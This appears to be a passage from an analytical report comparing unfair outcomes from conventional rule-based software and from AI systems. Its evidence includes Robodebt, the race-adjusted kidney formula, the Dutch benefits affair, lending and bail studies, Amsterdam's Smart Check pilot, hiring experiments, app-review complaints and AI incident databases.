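Australia's Robodebt scheme was unfair in another way. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover benefits overpaid as far back as 2010–11. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the department often had only a tax office total for a longer period. The software spread that total evenly over the fortnights. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, explains in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that the scheme then based the "debt" on the gap between this average and the income the person had reported.

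An invented example shows how this creates a debt from nothing. The full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and recipients lose 50 cents for each dollar they earn above A$100. A woman works for half the year, earning A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, and claims no benefit. For the other 13 fortnights she has no job, correctly reports earning nothing and receives A$500 each time. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so the software assumes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight:

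- Benefit due on the assumed income: 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$50
- Supposed overpayment: 13 × (500 − 50) = A$5,850

She owes nothing, but the software calculates a debt of A$5,850, nearly all the benefit she received.

Averaging income gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Whiteford points out that many recipients don't work standard full-time hours, and that students were particularly exposed to errors because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

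Averaging can also understate what people owe. Under the same invented rules, someone who repeatedly earns A$200 one fortnight and nothing the next should lose A$50 of benefit in each working fortnight. Their average income is A$100 a fortnight, so the software would calculate no reduction. Averaging was therefore unreliable for anyone with uneven pay.

A careful official could have caught many of these errors by asking for payslips. Self-Employed Australia quotes the Royal Commission's report on how practice changed. Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined a person's file, spoke to them and used legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to provide details that contradicted the income figure or face a debt and possibly a 10% penalty. Some needed evidence of earnings from years earlier.

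Automation also increased the number of people affected. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 of some 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, while the new system could reportedly send up to 20,000 notices a week. In 2020 the government agreed to repay 470,000 wrongly issued debts, which it first valued at A$721 million. In 2021 a court approved a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion, which included A$751 million in repayments and the cancellation of outstanding debts. About 400,000 people were due to share in the compensation.

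### What the Royal Commission found

The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* concludes in its report summary that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Commissioner Catherine Holmes calls the method "patently unreliable" in the preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Commission also heard that welfare fraud was minuscule, according to a government summary from DFAT, although ministers had suggested otherwise for years.

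The fault was known almost from the start. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, reports that another department, Social Services, warned in January and February 2015 that the plan might need a change in the law. The proposal to cabinet did not disclose the intended use of averaging, and the Commission found it misleading. Whiteford publicly warned about averaging in 2017. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared the other four people it investigated.

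Secrecy made the system opaque, which contributed to the unfair outcomes. Debt notices did not explain the calculation, and ministers did not get a full description of it, although it was simple enough for a school pupil to check.

Robodebt's unfairness, unlike that of the St George's program, did not depend on a difference between groups. The software did not use race or sex, and a paired test that changed only those details would have found no difference. It assigned people debts they did not owe, which would have been unfair even if the false debts had fallen equally on men and women and on every ethnic group. It may also have caused disparities, since irregular work is more common in some groups, but the case against the scheme did not depend on them. Most fairness measures used on AI systems compare groups, so a program like Robodebt could pass them while being wrong about hundreds of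 thousands of people.

### A race coefficient in a kidney test

Some medical formulas explicitly included race, and doctors defended this as more accurate. In 2020, Darshali Vyas and colleagues listed many such formulas in the New England Journal of Medicine. One calculator gave Black and Hispanic women a lower estimated chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. The most widely used of these formulas estimated kidney function.

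Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product of muscle, from the blood. Laboratories measure creatinine and convert it into an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), roughly the amount of blood the kidneys filter per minute. A common formula from 2009 was:

eGFR = 141 × min(C/κ, 1)^α × max(C/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

C is the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre. For men, κ is 0.9 and α is −0.411, and for women, κ is 0.7 and α is −0.329. The last factor raised every Black patient's result by 15.9%. An earlier formula, from 1999, had raised it by about a fifth.

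For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6, the formula gives an eGFR of 18.6 if the laboratory records him as white and 21.5 if it records him as Black. In the United States, patients not yet on dialysis can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR is 20 or below. With the same blood test, the man would qualify if recorded as white but not if recorded as Black.

A Black patient had to wait until the unadjusted figure fell to 20 / 1.159, or about 17.3. If kidney function declined by two points a year, that took about 16 months longer. Waiting time strongly affects who receives a kidney, so the delay could cause a patient to miss a transplant or spend longer on dialysis. The higher estimate could also help some patients, for instance by keeping them eligible for a drug that doctors avoid when kidney function is poor.

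This formula is a borderline case between written and learned rules. Researchers chose its variables, including race, and used regression to fit the coefficients to data from patients whose filtration rate had been measured directly. At the same creatinine level, Black participants had a higher measured rate on average. Researchers suggested that greater muscle mass explained the difference, but the evidence for this was weak, and race is a crude substitute for muscle mass. Laboratories then programmed the published formula as a fixed rule, so any doctor could read the race coefficient.

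Removing it involved a real trade-off. Lesley Inker and colleagues compared the options in 2021, using patients with directly measured filtration rates:

| Formula | Typical error for Black patients | Typical error for other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 formula without the race factor | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| New formula, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

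The gap between the groups' typical errors is larger with the new formula than with the old one (7.5 points against 3.2), and it runs in the opposite direction. Someone who cares most about equal calibration could therefore prefer the old formula. The argument for the new one is that it gives the same result to people with the same blood test, age and sex, and no longer makes Black patients who need specialist care appear healthier than they are. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, improves the estimate without using race. The lending audit by Coots and colleagues raised a similar dilemma about using race.

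In September 2021 a task force of American kidney organisations recommended the new formula. The US transplant network banned race-based eGFR calculations for its waiting list in July 2022. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to find Black patients who would have qualified earlier under a race-neutral formula and to apply for the missing waiting time. By March 2024 more than 14,000 patients had gained an average of about two years of waiting time. Hospitals could identify these patients because they had old creatinine results to run through the new formula. The correction could not help patients who had already died or become too ill for a transplant.

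### Rules, a risk model and officials in the Dutch benefits affair

Written rules and officials' decisions caused much of the harm in the Dutch childcare-benefits affair. The Dutch tax authority also used an algorithm that discriminated, and many accounts focus on it. The authority paid parents a benefit in advance that covered most of their childcare costs, and later checked whether they had been entitled to it. Over more than a decade, it wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, many of whom fell deep into debt.

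Under the harshest rule, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit if parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs. For example, a parent with costs of €12,000 might receive €10,800 and be able to prove paying only €1,000 of the remaining €1,200. A proportionate rule would cover 90% of the proven €11,800, or €10,620, and reclaim €180. The all-or-nothing rule reclaimed the full €10,800. The authority believed that the law required this, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until it changed its interpretation in October 2019.

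From 2013 the authority also used a risk model trained on past applications to predict which new ones were likely to contain errors. The model scored each application, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using this input was discriminatory, since the tax authority could have checked entitlement with less intrusive information. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the reviewers did not know why an application had received a high score, so they had little basis for questioning the score.

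Officials also discriminated without the model. They searched for applicants by nationality when they suspected organised fraud. In one investigation, they stopped payments to more than 200 families who used the same childminding agency, without first establishing what each family had done. They labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred those parents from repaying in instalments. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned the following month.

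The model affected which parents officials checked, and the repayment rule largely determined how much a mistake cost them. Under a proportionate rule, the parent in the example would have lost €180 after an unfair check. Without the model, officials would have picked applications another way, possibly also by nationality, and the parents they picked would still have faced the full reclaim. The affair is therefore good evidence that a learned model can add discrimination to an already unfair process, but not that conventional software would have treated these families fairly. Attributing the whole result to either kind of software would be misleading, as with the American tax audits.

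Investigators could find the model's most obvious fault without decoding the model, because its list of inputs included nationality. It would have been harder to find out whether other inputs, such as income or family size, acted as proxies for ethnicity.

### Finding a faulty rule and correcting it

People who examined the written rules in these cases could identify the faulty step, whether it was a penalty for a surname, an average over 26 fortnights or a factor of 1.159. Bommasani and colleagues, by contrast, could measure adverse impact in the pymetrics models but could not explain why it arose. This is a practical advantage of conventional software, because a court can strike down a calculation and a regulator can tell every laboratory to stop using a coefficient.

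The advantage did not lead to quick corrections, however. St George's used its program for about four years after the program took over the initial screening. Robodebt ran for more than three years after its automated phase began, and laboratories used race coefficients for over two decades. British police used their biased face-search system for about four years between its upgrade and the published test. These cases do not support the idea that people always find or stop an unfair written rule sooner than an unfair model.

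The delays had little to do with how hard the rules were to read. A manager at St George's silenced the person who objected, and Australian officials continued despite warnings. Doctors had read the race coefficient and mostly considered it sound science, so transparency alone could not have changed their minds. Besides readable rules, people need a reason to look, the power to object and some agreement about what is unfair.

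Even after someone identifies a fault, deleting it may not be enough. Removing the race factor from the 2009 formula without refitting the rest would have nearly doubled the typical error for Black patients, from 3.7 points too high to 7.1 too low. Replacing Robodebt's averages meant collecting payslips or bank records, the work the department had introduced automation to avoid.

These cases don't show how often conventional software is unfair. Inquiries and newspapers focus on programs that caused serious harm and leave out fair programs and unfair ones that nobody noticed. If investigators exposed 4 unfair programs among 100,000 conventional ones and 8 among 1,000 AI-based ones, the known rate would be 200 times as high for AI. But the true rates could be equal if investigators were 200 times as likely to examine an AI-based system. Nobody has reliable figures for the number of systems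 or how likely investigators are to examine them.

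## Automated decisions compared with human ones

AI often replaces human judgement rather than older software. A bank may have used loan officers before it adopted a model, and a city may have used caseworkers. The people affected then need to know whether the model treats them more fairly than they were treated before. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that a model is easier to test for discrimination than a person, but it can still make unfair decisions.

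A model that treats people more fairly than the officials it replaces may still be less fair than a well-made checklist. Replacing an official with a model automates the decision and also bases it on a rule learned from data. Conventional software can automate the same decision with a rule that people wrote. If automation alone reduces unfairness, that favours conventional software as much as AI.

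### Mortgages with and without a loan officer

Discrimination in interest rates is unusually easy to test for in the US mortgage market. Two government-sponsored enterprises (GSEs), Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, guarantee many mortgages against default, for a fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Borrowers who match on both carry the same risk for the lender, so any difference in their interest rates comes from the lender's pricing.

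Using this method, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues estimated in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2019) that Latinx and African-American borrowers paid 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points) more than comparable borrowers on loans to buy a home. On a $250,000 loan, that is almost $200 a year. They also reported that fintech lenders discriminated 40% less than face-to-face lenders. NBER's summary of the working paper, *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* (2019), reports a fintech gap of 5.3 basis points for these loans, or about $130 a year on the same loan.

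The working paper also found that face-to-face lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while fintech lenders showed no difference. Because of the guarantee, a lender loses money by turning away a qualified applicant, so the researchers attributed these rejections to loan officers' prejudice. Higher interest rates, by contrast, are profitable. The researchers suggest that both kinds of lender may charge more where they have little competition or to people who seem unlikely to compare offers, which software can do as well as a loan officer can.

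The published article was less favourable to fintech. Bartlett and colleagues (2022) found that fintech lenders had similar disparities to other lenders for GSE mortgages, the kind on which the working paper had based its claim. Their disparities were lower only for some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), namely mortgages issued between 2009 and 2015 and refinancing in 2018 and 2019. The article's abstract does not mention approvals. The "40% less" figure is therefore out of date and is not good evidence that algorithms lend more fairly.

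Neither version tests machine learning directly. The NBER summary describes fintech lending as lending through online or app-based applications, which 45% of the largest US mortgage lenders offered by 2019. A lender can take applications through an app and still set its interest rates with a table that a manager wrote.

### Small-business loans without credit risk

Research on the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) comes closer to isolating the effect of automation. Under this program, private lenders lent US businesses about $800 billion during the COVID-19 pandemic. The lenders decided which firms to serve, but the government bore the risk of default, so lenders had little reason to predict who would repay, which is the main use of a learned credit model.

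Howell, Kuchler and colleagues found in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024) that Black-owned firms got their Paycheck Protection Program loans mainly from automated fintech lenders, especially in areas with high racial animus. NBER's *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* (2021) reports that these firms were least likely to get the loans from small and mid-sized banks, where personal judgement was most likely to matter.

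Firms partly choose where to apply, so this pattern alone does not prove that automation helped. Better evidence is that traditional banks' PPP lending to Black-owned firms rose after those banks automated their loan processing. Howell and colleagues conclude that differences in application behaviour, existing bank relationships, firm performance and fraud cannot fully explain their findings.

According to the study, automation helped by removing some human bias, letting banks reach more places, and making small loans worth processing. The last change can narrow a racial gap even if nobody's attitude changes. Suppose a bank earns a 5% fee on each loan, and processing an application takes $1,000 of staff time. A $15,000 loan earns $750, so the bank loses $250 on it. If software cuts the processing cost to $100, the bank makes a $650 profit on the same loan. If Black-owned firms ask for smaller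 loans on average, they gain most from the change.

In slides for an earlier version of the study, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2021) distinguished this kind of automation from complex algorithms, which they thought might lead to more discrimination. A program following written rules could check payroll records and send out the money. The PPP results therefore favour software over human discretion, but they give no reason to prefer AI to conventional software.

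### Bail decisions

Prediction matters much more in bail decisions. A US judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home by predicting what the defendant would do if released. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on past cases from New York City, using the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record but not race. They then simulated what would have happened if the model's predictions had determined who was jailed.

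The model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider, but the simulation showed reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime.

These figures are hard to verify because courts learn only what released defendants do. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this as the selective labels problem, in which the data come from the same decisions that the new system is supposed to improve. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge releases 60 whose relatives come to court to support them, and 6 of them (10%) later fail to appear. The judge jails the other 40, of whom 14 (35%) would have failed to appear.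 A model trained on the records estimates a 10% risk for people with this file, when the true average is 20%.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by relying on the fact that courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 fail to appear, while a strict judge releases 80 of 100, of whom 15 fail to appear. The researchers can use the model to choose 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If 6 of those 10 had failed to appear, 12 failures remain among the other 80, which is 3 fewer than the strict judge had. This comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, because the outcomes for all 90 are on record.

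This test can show only whether a model would make better choices about which additional people to jail, not what would happen if it released people whom even lenient judges jail. The headline simulations include such people, so they still rely on estimates of how those people would have behaved.

The model did not automatically reduce racial disparities. When it ranked defendants by risk alone, it would have jailed a slightly larger share of Black defendants than the judges did. When the researchers required equal release rates for all racial groups, the model still cut crime by about 23%, which was most of the reduction it achieved without that requirement.

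Here the benefit does seem to come from learning, since it depends on predicting risk better than judges do. But the study does not show how much of the gain a short written point score could have achieved. It is also a simulation, and real judges who receive a risk score can ignore it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried a machine-learning model called Smart Check on real welfare applications. Caseworkers review every application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city hoped that Smart Check could take over the first review, flag fewer people and find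 more real errors.

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affects a score. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, then tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts reviewed the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants.

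The table gives results for the original model from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

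The city chose the second row as its measure of fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. By the measure in the last row, however, a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch.

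The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern. Lighthouse Reports judged that this first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

To correct the model, the city gave more weight in training to past cases of Western applicants who had needed investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the reverse cases. This weakened the link between background and suspicion in the data, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the correction widened a gap the city had not checked, between full-time parents and other applicants. The city stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than staff did on almost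 all sensitive characteristics.

### What happened in the live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, and the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

The model also flagged more people than the city had intended. More than half of its training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants, so a cut-off that suited the training data was probably too low for ordinary applications. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, even though the city had chosen a readable model.

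Chance may have contributed to the difference. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 13.5% of the men and 16.5% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. The gap of 3 percentage points is within the margin of error of about 3.5 points, so an unbiased model could have produced it.

The model also performed worse than the city had hoped. In internal tests before the pilot, it had been 20% more accurate than caseworkers, but the journalists report that in the pilot it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Accounts of the pilot's design conflict. The republished article describes a caseworker reviewing the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports explains in its technical account that the model fully replaced the old process, so a direct comparison was impossible.

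In early November 2023, an adviser who had monitored the algorithm's development recommended that the city stop using it. According to openresearch.amsterdam's *Project overview*, the adviser warned that the algorithm would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that nobody had shown it to be necessary or useful enough to justify that risk. The city stopped the pilot later that month and went back to its caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that this also meant choosing a biased process. Both the pilot and the caseworkers were biased against women and Dutch nationals, so it is unclear whether the return to caseworkers made the reviews fairer.

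The trial also did not include conventional software. Amsterdam had once used a Fraud Scorecard that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. The city could have run such a scorecard, or a better one, on the same applications, but the published results cover only the model and the caseworkers.

### Field experiments in hiring

Recent hiring experiments offer stronger comparisons between people and AI. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They randomly varied the kind of interview and whether applicants expected a person or an AI system to assess it. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool then scored the same 1,019 recorded interviews.

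The AI tool scored women and under-represented minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic applicants, about 0.2 standard deviations higher than the recruiters did. This had a large effect on who came out on top:

| | Share of people interviewed | Share of recruiters' top 10% | Share of AI tool's top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 41% | 37% | 58% |
| Under-represented minorities | 32% | 30% | 42% |

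The AI tool's list was more diverse but not more balanced. Women were about 0.85 times as likely as men to make the recruiters' list, while men were about half as likely as women to make the AI tool's list. An impact ratio of 0.5 would normally alarm an auditor, but it may be justified if the women gave better interviews, which the ratio does not measure.

Avery and colleagues looked up applicants' careers on LinkedIn a year later to judge whether the AI tool or the recruiters had scored them more accurately. Applicants whom the AI tool scored one standard deviation higher were 7 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 4 points for recruiters' scores. Recruiters' scores added almost no predictive power when combined with the AI tool's. An applicant's first answer also tended to influence how recruiters scored the others, and recruiters' scores drifted over the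 working day.

This measure is useful but imperfect, because other employers' hiring decisions can be biased too. More than 60% of the 100 largest US companies used the same interview platform. If some of those employers relied on its scores, the AI tool would partly have been predicting the results of its own scores. Applicants in the pymetrics audit similarly faced repeated rejection by one vendor's models.

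The experiment does not show whether machine learning caused the difference in scores, because the AI tool used only transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the applicants. Recruiters who read transcripts might also have given women higher scores, and employers can hide faces and voices without machine learning. The AI tool's scores also depended on human judgement, because it had learned from more than 125,000 interviews that human experts had rated.

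*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, by the economist Bo Cowgill, sets out a theory of how a model trained on biased decisions can become less biased than the people who made them, provided the decisions are inconsistent enough. If recruiters always reject applicants without a famous degree, the records contain no evidence of how those applicants would have done. But if recruiters occasionally interview some of them on a whim, and they do as well as everyone else, a model can learn that the degree doesn't matter. Cowgill expects this to reduce bias in most cases but rarely to eliminate it.

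Automation can also put women at a disadvantage before anyone scores them. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, 85% of applicants who only had to confirm their interest did so, compared with 68% of those invited to a live online interview who took part and 40% of those asked to record one who completed it. Men and women were equally likely to confirm their interest, but women were 5 percentage points less likely to complete a recorded interview. Telling applicants that AI would assess them made no significant difference, so the recorded format seems to have been the main deterrent.

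A larger experiment used AI to interview applicants but left every hiring decision to human recruiters. In *Voice AI and Job Interviews*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. About 70,000 people applied, all for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The AI-led interviews raised job offers by 12% and the number of people who started work by 18%, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025).

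Applicants reported gender discrimination half as often after an AI interview as after a human one, Jabarian told Chicago Booth. But the researchers found no evidence that the human recruiters had discriminated, according to Poets&Quants for Execs. The result therefore reflects applicants' perceptions and does not show that hiring became fairer.

Employers can also use AI to advise people and leave the decision to them. In earlier experiments, Avery and colleagues found that human evaluators rated women lower than men, but the gap closed when the evaluators saw the applicants' AI scores. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Bogers, 2026) compared manual searches, AI matching and a combination of the two on a working recruitment platform, and found that the combination produced the fairest lists by gender. Recruiters who looked at the recommended candidates before searching for others went on to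 view and contact a fairer mix of men and women.

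## User complaints, practitioner reports and incident counts

App reviews, interviews and lists of incidents cover far more software than audits and experiments, which examine a few systems closely. These reports are limited as evidence of how common unfair outcomes are, because they include only what somebody noticed and chose to report, and nearly all of the available collections concern AI.

### Complaints about 108 apps

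Rezaei Nasab and colleagues assumed that AI-based apps were more likely to behave unfairly. They started from lists of almost 57,000 Android apps that contain at least one AI software library and kept the 108 with at least 10,000 reviews each. After removing very short and non-English reviews, they had 9,475,506 left.

The researchers labelled 2,605 reviews by hand and used them to train a logistic regression classifier. They defined fairness complaints broadly, including those from users who felt that an app or its owner treated them differently because of a characteristic such as age, gender or language, and those from users who found a decision or policy inconsistent, unexplained or unreasonable. The classifier marked 91,974 reviews, or 0.97%, as fairness complaints.

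| App category | Share marked as fairness complaints | Marked reviews | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 1.76% | 28,304 | 1,610,525 |
| Social | 1.64% | 23,602 | 1,435,621 |
| Finance | 0.39% | 332 | 84,209 |
| Photography | 0.35% | 3,888 | 1,095,201 |
| Business | 0.16% | 258 | 160,373 |
| Auto and vehicles | 0.08% | 9 | 10,727 |

Communication and social apps account for 56% of the marked reviews. The low rate for finance is based on four apps and does not mean that finance apps treat people more fairly, since someone refused a loan cannot see how the lender treated other applicants. Users of a messaging app, by comparison, can see when a friend's phone has a feature theirs lacks.

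The overall figure of 0.97% is probably much too low. To check the classifier, the researchers read 400 reviews that it marked as fairness complaints and 400 that it did not. Of the marked reviews, 355 were real complaints, a precision of 88.75%. The reported recall of 95.17% means that the classifier found 355 of the 373 real complaints in the sample and missed 18, all among the 400 unmarked reviews.

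But half of that sample were marked reviews, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of all reviews. If the rate of 18 complaints in 400 holds for all the unmarked reviews, about 420,000 of them were also complaints. Complaints would then make up about 5% of all reviews, and the classifier would have found only about one in six of them. Because the sample of 400 is small, the share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 7%.

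### What users complained about and what owners replied

The researchers used software to sort the marked reviews into ten clusters, dropped two that were too loose, and read the 30 most typical reviews in each of the others. They found six kinds of complaint:

- worse features or later updates on some phones and platforms
- missing or poorly supported languages
- unfair or unexplained treatment of videos and other content that users post
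- discrimination by gender or race
- political bias in what an app censors or promotes
- unfair or misleading advertising and subscriptions

The first and third kinds of complaint were the most common. In a typical complaint of the first kind, an Android user wanted the dark mode that iPhone users already had. The lack of dark mode did not come from a model's output, and neither does an app's lack of Urdu or a subscription price that users in poorer countries cannot afford. Rezaei Nasab and colleagues acknowledge that not all six kinds of complaint involve the apps' AI components.

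Complaints about recommendations and moderation are more likely than other complaints to involve AI. One creator with 38,000 followers complained of getting fewer than 200 views, but could not tell whether a trained model, a written rule or the followers' lack of interest was responsible. An app can contain an AI library and still consist mostly of conventional code, so many of the 91,974 reviews may be complaints about conventional software or company policy.

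App owners replied to 4,911 of the marked reviews, about one in 19. Rezaei Nasab and colleagues analysed 2,248 of the replies and found six explanations. Owners blamed copyright (which kept iPhone emojis off Android phones), the difficulty of developing a feature for one platform, faulty code, outside factors such as a phone without the right font, the cost of running the app, and users who had misunderstood how it worked.

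The list included neither biased training data nor opaque rules. The closest case was a chatbot that had produced racist messages about an ethnic group. Its owner replied that AI models can give untrue answers when those answers seem relevant to the conversation, and asked the user to downvote such messages. The researchers classed this as a fault.

The replies are weak evidence about causes, though. Because they are public, an app owner who admitted that a model had learned racial bias would risk bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit, so copyright and cost are safer explanations. The staff who write the replies may not know how another company trained the model in their app. Some complaints, such as those about a missing emoji, also give them no reason to mention training data.

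Rezaei Nasab and colleagues studied only AI-based apps. They suggested that others apply their method to apps with and without AI, but no later study appears to have made the comparison.

### What practitioners write and say

People who build software blame data for unfairness. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) reviewed blog posts, company reports and similar writing from outside academic journals. It took the top 100 results from each of four Google searches and kept the 65 relevant articles. It extracted 686 passages from them, 231 of which concerned the causes of unfairness.

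| Cause | Passages | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Biased or unrepresentative data | 112 | 36 |
| Design of the algorithm or model | 48 | 26 |
| Human judgement | 28 | 15 |
| Gaps in evaluation and transparency | 8 | 6 |
| Inequality in society | 7 | 6 |

Opacity gets much less attention than data. Models that people cannot interpret are one of several items in the second row, and the fourth row is partly about companies sharing too little data.

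These numbers measure how often writers mention a cause, not how often it makes software unfair. An article that mentions biased data five times can add five passages to the count, and ten articles can retell the same scandal. All four searches required the words "AI", "machine learning" or an equivalent, so the review shows what people who write about AI believe about it, and probably missed articles about conventional software, such as one about a badly written benefits formula.

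Interviews give more detail but have the same limitation. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 people at one South American software company with 1,200 employees. They worked on four AI projects, including a sign-language translator and a face-recognition system. They tested for bias mostly in improvised ways, and data scientists and programmers did most of this testing, with little help from the company's professional testers.

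Some of the difficulties they described match the two usual arguments about AI. They lacked data on under-represented groups, and one worried that a system would learn from irrelevant features such as skin colour. They also struggled with models whose behaviour they could not explain. But they complained just as much about short deadlines, poor tools and colleagues who knew little about fairness. Those problems could also affect a team writing rules by hand, although the researchers did not interview one.

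### How incidents get into a database

Incident databases record events instead of opinions. The two best-known are the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors maintain, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218.

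Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, but 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most of them sent in news stories they had read. Editors then decide whether each story describes a new incident. The OECD's monitor uses language models to pick out relevant news stories, and it may count one event twice if articles about it appear more than four days apart.

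According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the AI Incident Database draws almost exclusively on English-language media reports and favours surprising or controversial events. An incident therefore usually has to interest a journalist before it is recorded. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, reports that such databases also over-represent large companies from the English-speaking world.

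Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps an incident must pass to enter a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it. The database then has to capture the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Differences at each step compound. If 80% of one kind of incident passes each step and 50% of another kind does, about 26% of the first kind and fewer than 2% of the second enter the database. If the two kinds are equally common, the first will appear in the database about 17 times as often.

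This process records gradual discrimination poorly. Mengesha and colleagues give an example that would probably go unrecorded, in which a credit model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people in certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model. Incident databases therefore miss much of the unfairness that AI-based software causes, too.

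### Why the counts are not rates

For most uses of AI, nobody knows how many systems are running or how many decisions they make, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm the way aviation authorities calculate deaths per passenger mile. The number of recorded incidents is roughly the number of decisions multiplied by the rate of harm per decision and the share of harms that get reported. If companies make twice as many decisions with AI and journalists report three times as large a share of the harms, the count rises sixfold even if the software is as fair as before.

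Entries in incident databases can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 entries for 2025. They estimated that these represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 conversations, almost all of them in a few entries that summarised many cases.

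These databases mostly omit failures of conventional software because such failures are out of scope. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to exclude an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The rule is sensible for a database about AI, but it means that nobody can use the database to compare AI with conventional software.

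The AIAAIC repository is a partial exception because it covers algorithms and automation as well as AI. But like the others, it relies on public reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of its incidents came from the United States.

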